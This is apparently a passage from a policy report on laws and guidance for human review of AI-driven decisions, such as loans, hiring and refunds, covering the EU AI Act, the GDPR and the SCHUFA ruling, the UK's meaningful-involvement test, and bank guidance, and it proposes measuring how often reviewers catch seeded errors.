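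The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a lender, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must monitor the system and suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if a borrower complains later than that. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

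None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just described, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on a further delay if technical standards are late. The amendments did not change the core requirements, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

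A high-risk system in use before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could matter a good deal for agents, because companies often change an agent's instructions, tools and models. A lender that installs an agent in November 2027 would have to judge whether each update changes the design significantly.

Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, human involvement can't change what a system is for, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains. Oversight is a duty that comes with the category. The guidelines were still a draft in mid-November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) noted that a system's actual influence on employment decisions is what counts. A company that builds its own agent to sift CVs may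 also take on the provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*) if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

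In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost every case where the score was low.

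Under the judgment, a nominal human decision-maker is not enough, because the test is how much the machine influences the outcome. But the judgment sets no threshold for excessive reliance, and it concerned a score passed from one company to another. A court would still have to decide how far that reasoning applies to a reviewer who approves decisions by her own employer's agent.

Influence is also an imperfect measure of good review. A lender's staff may follow a score in almost every case because it is almost always right.

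### The UK's test, and California's new law

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same words appear in the parallel rules for law enforcement in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act.

The consequences of failing this test are now milder. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. Emma Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new approach as more permissive and based on safeguards. A company may now let software decide alone in many more cases, but it must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human review. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as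 health records.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* sets out that the rules apply only to significant decisions about people. Most refund decisions probably don't qualify, though a customer could argue that refusing money the law entitles her to has a legal effect. Refusing someone a loan or a job qualifies much more clearly.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* distinguishes human *involvement*, which takes place while a company is making a decision, from human *intervention*, a review that someone can request afterwards. A lender can therefore admit that software decides each case, instead of pretending that a hurried employee does, and spend the time on careful reviews for people who ask. That is more honest and may well lead to better decisions for those people, but it does nothing for applicants who never ask. There could be many of them, given that Cigna expected only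 5% of patients to appeal.

The ICO's view of what counts as meaningful human involvement is still developing. In 2019 it wrote that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It published new draft guidance on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says this will inform a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

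California's September 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same difficulty. An employer could respond by having a manager confirm each dismissal. How much the law protects workers will depend on how closely that manager must examine each case and whether she can refuse without harming her own position.

### Guidance for banks and for agents

IMDA's framework of January 2026 is voluntary but deals directly with agents. Bengio and colleagues report that, besides high-stakes and irreversible actions, its triggers for human approval include unusual behaviour by the agent and any limit the user has set. For jobs that cross company boundaries, they suggest that whoever operates the software coordinating the agents should maintain oversight across the whole chain, and that whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs should be responsible for reversing its effects.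 This would often make the retailer responsible for both.

US banking regulators have long asked for "effective challenge" of banks' models. The phrase comes from their 2011 guidance on model risk and means critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank can still apply the principle to a review loop by having someone outside the business challenge the claim that its reviewers catch errors.

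Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, financial regulators can take action against her personally, but they have to show that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. This works against the moral crumple zone, since it directs attention to the person who decided how many reviewers to hire.

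In a submission that also discusses named owners, JPMorganChase recommends human approval for irreversible or high-impact actions. The bank says this review has practical limits when many agents work together, so firms should add preventive controls and automatic escalation. It also wants firms to keep records that let someone reconstruct who authorised an action and how that authority passed from one agent to another. To judge whether oversight works, it recommends studying patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override, which could reveal rubber-stamping.

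Such patterns are useful warnings but, like the approval rate alone, can't provide a detection rate. JPMorganChase mentions sampling and testing as forms of oversight, but it doesn't propose testing reviewers with known errors. The bank asks the Financial Stability Board for illustrative practices instead of fixed technical requirements, and it has an interest in flexible rules because it would have to follow them. It also wants vendors to meet minimum standards and share enough information for customers to evaluate their agents, which would help smaller companies too.

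### Do the rules require evidence that reviewers catch errors?

A company could satisfy most of these texts with an organisation chart, training certificates and a list of approvals.

| Rule or guidance | Must a company show that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not expressly. A regulator could argue that people who miss most errors don't "effectively" oversee a system |
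| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | No. The question is how strongly the decision depends on the machine |
| UK's test of meaningful involvement | No. A company may have to show that reviewers genuinely assessed cases, which they can do and still miss the error |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Partly. It asks for regular audits of whether oversight is effective, but it is voluntary |
| US model-risk guidance | No. It is about testing models, and it now leaves out agents |
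| UK senior managers' regime | No, but a measured detection rate would help a manager show that she took reasonable steps |
| JPMorganChase's submission | No. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns in verdicts |

Regulators in some other fields require evidence that reviewers are competent, such as the EU's minimum scores for airport screeners. No such rule exists for staff who approve loans assessed by an AI agent, although a family can lose its home if a loan is wrongly refused.

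Setting the same legal minimum detection rate for every reviewer would probably be a mistake. Catching 25% of errors is enough to make reviewing a $400 refund worthwhile, but that rate would be alarming for a decision that could ruin someone. Companies would also be tempted to test their reviewers with easy errors to meet the minimum. A better rule might require a company that relies on human review as a safeguard to measure its reviewers' detection rate, have someone outside the business check the test, and give the result to the regulator. The company would then have to explain why that rate is good enough for the kind of decision being reviewed.

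Some companies review too few decisions for this to work. The retailer can easily add 100 seeded errors to a month's queue, but a lender whose staff review 20 disputed mortgages a month can't. The lender could test its reviewers outside their normal work on old cases with known mistakes, or build a shared set of test cases with other lenders. Reviewers who know they are being tested will be more alert than usual, so the test would overstate how well they normally catch errors. If they still do badly, the lender can't rely on their approval.
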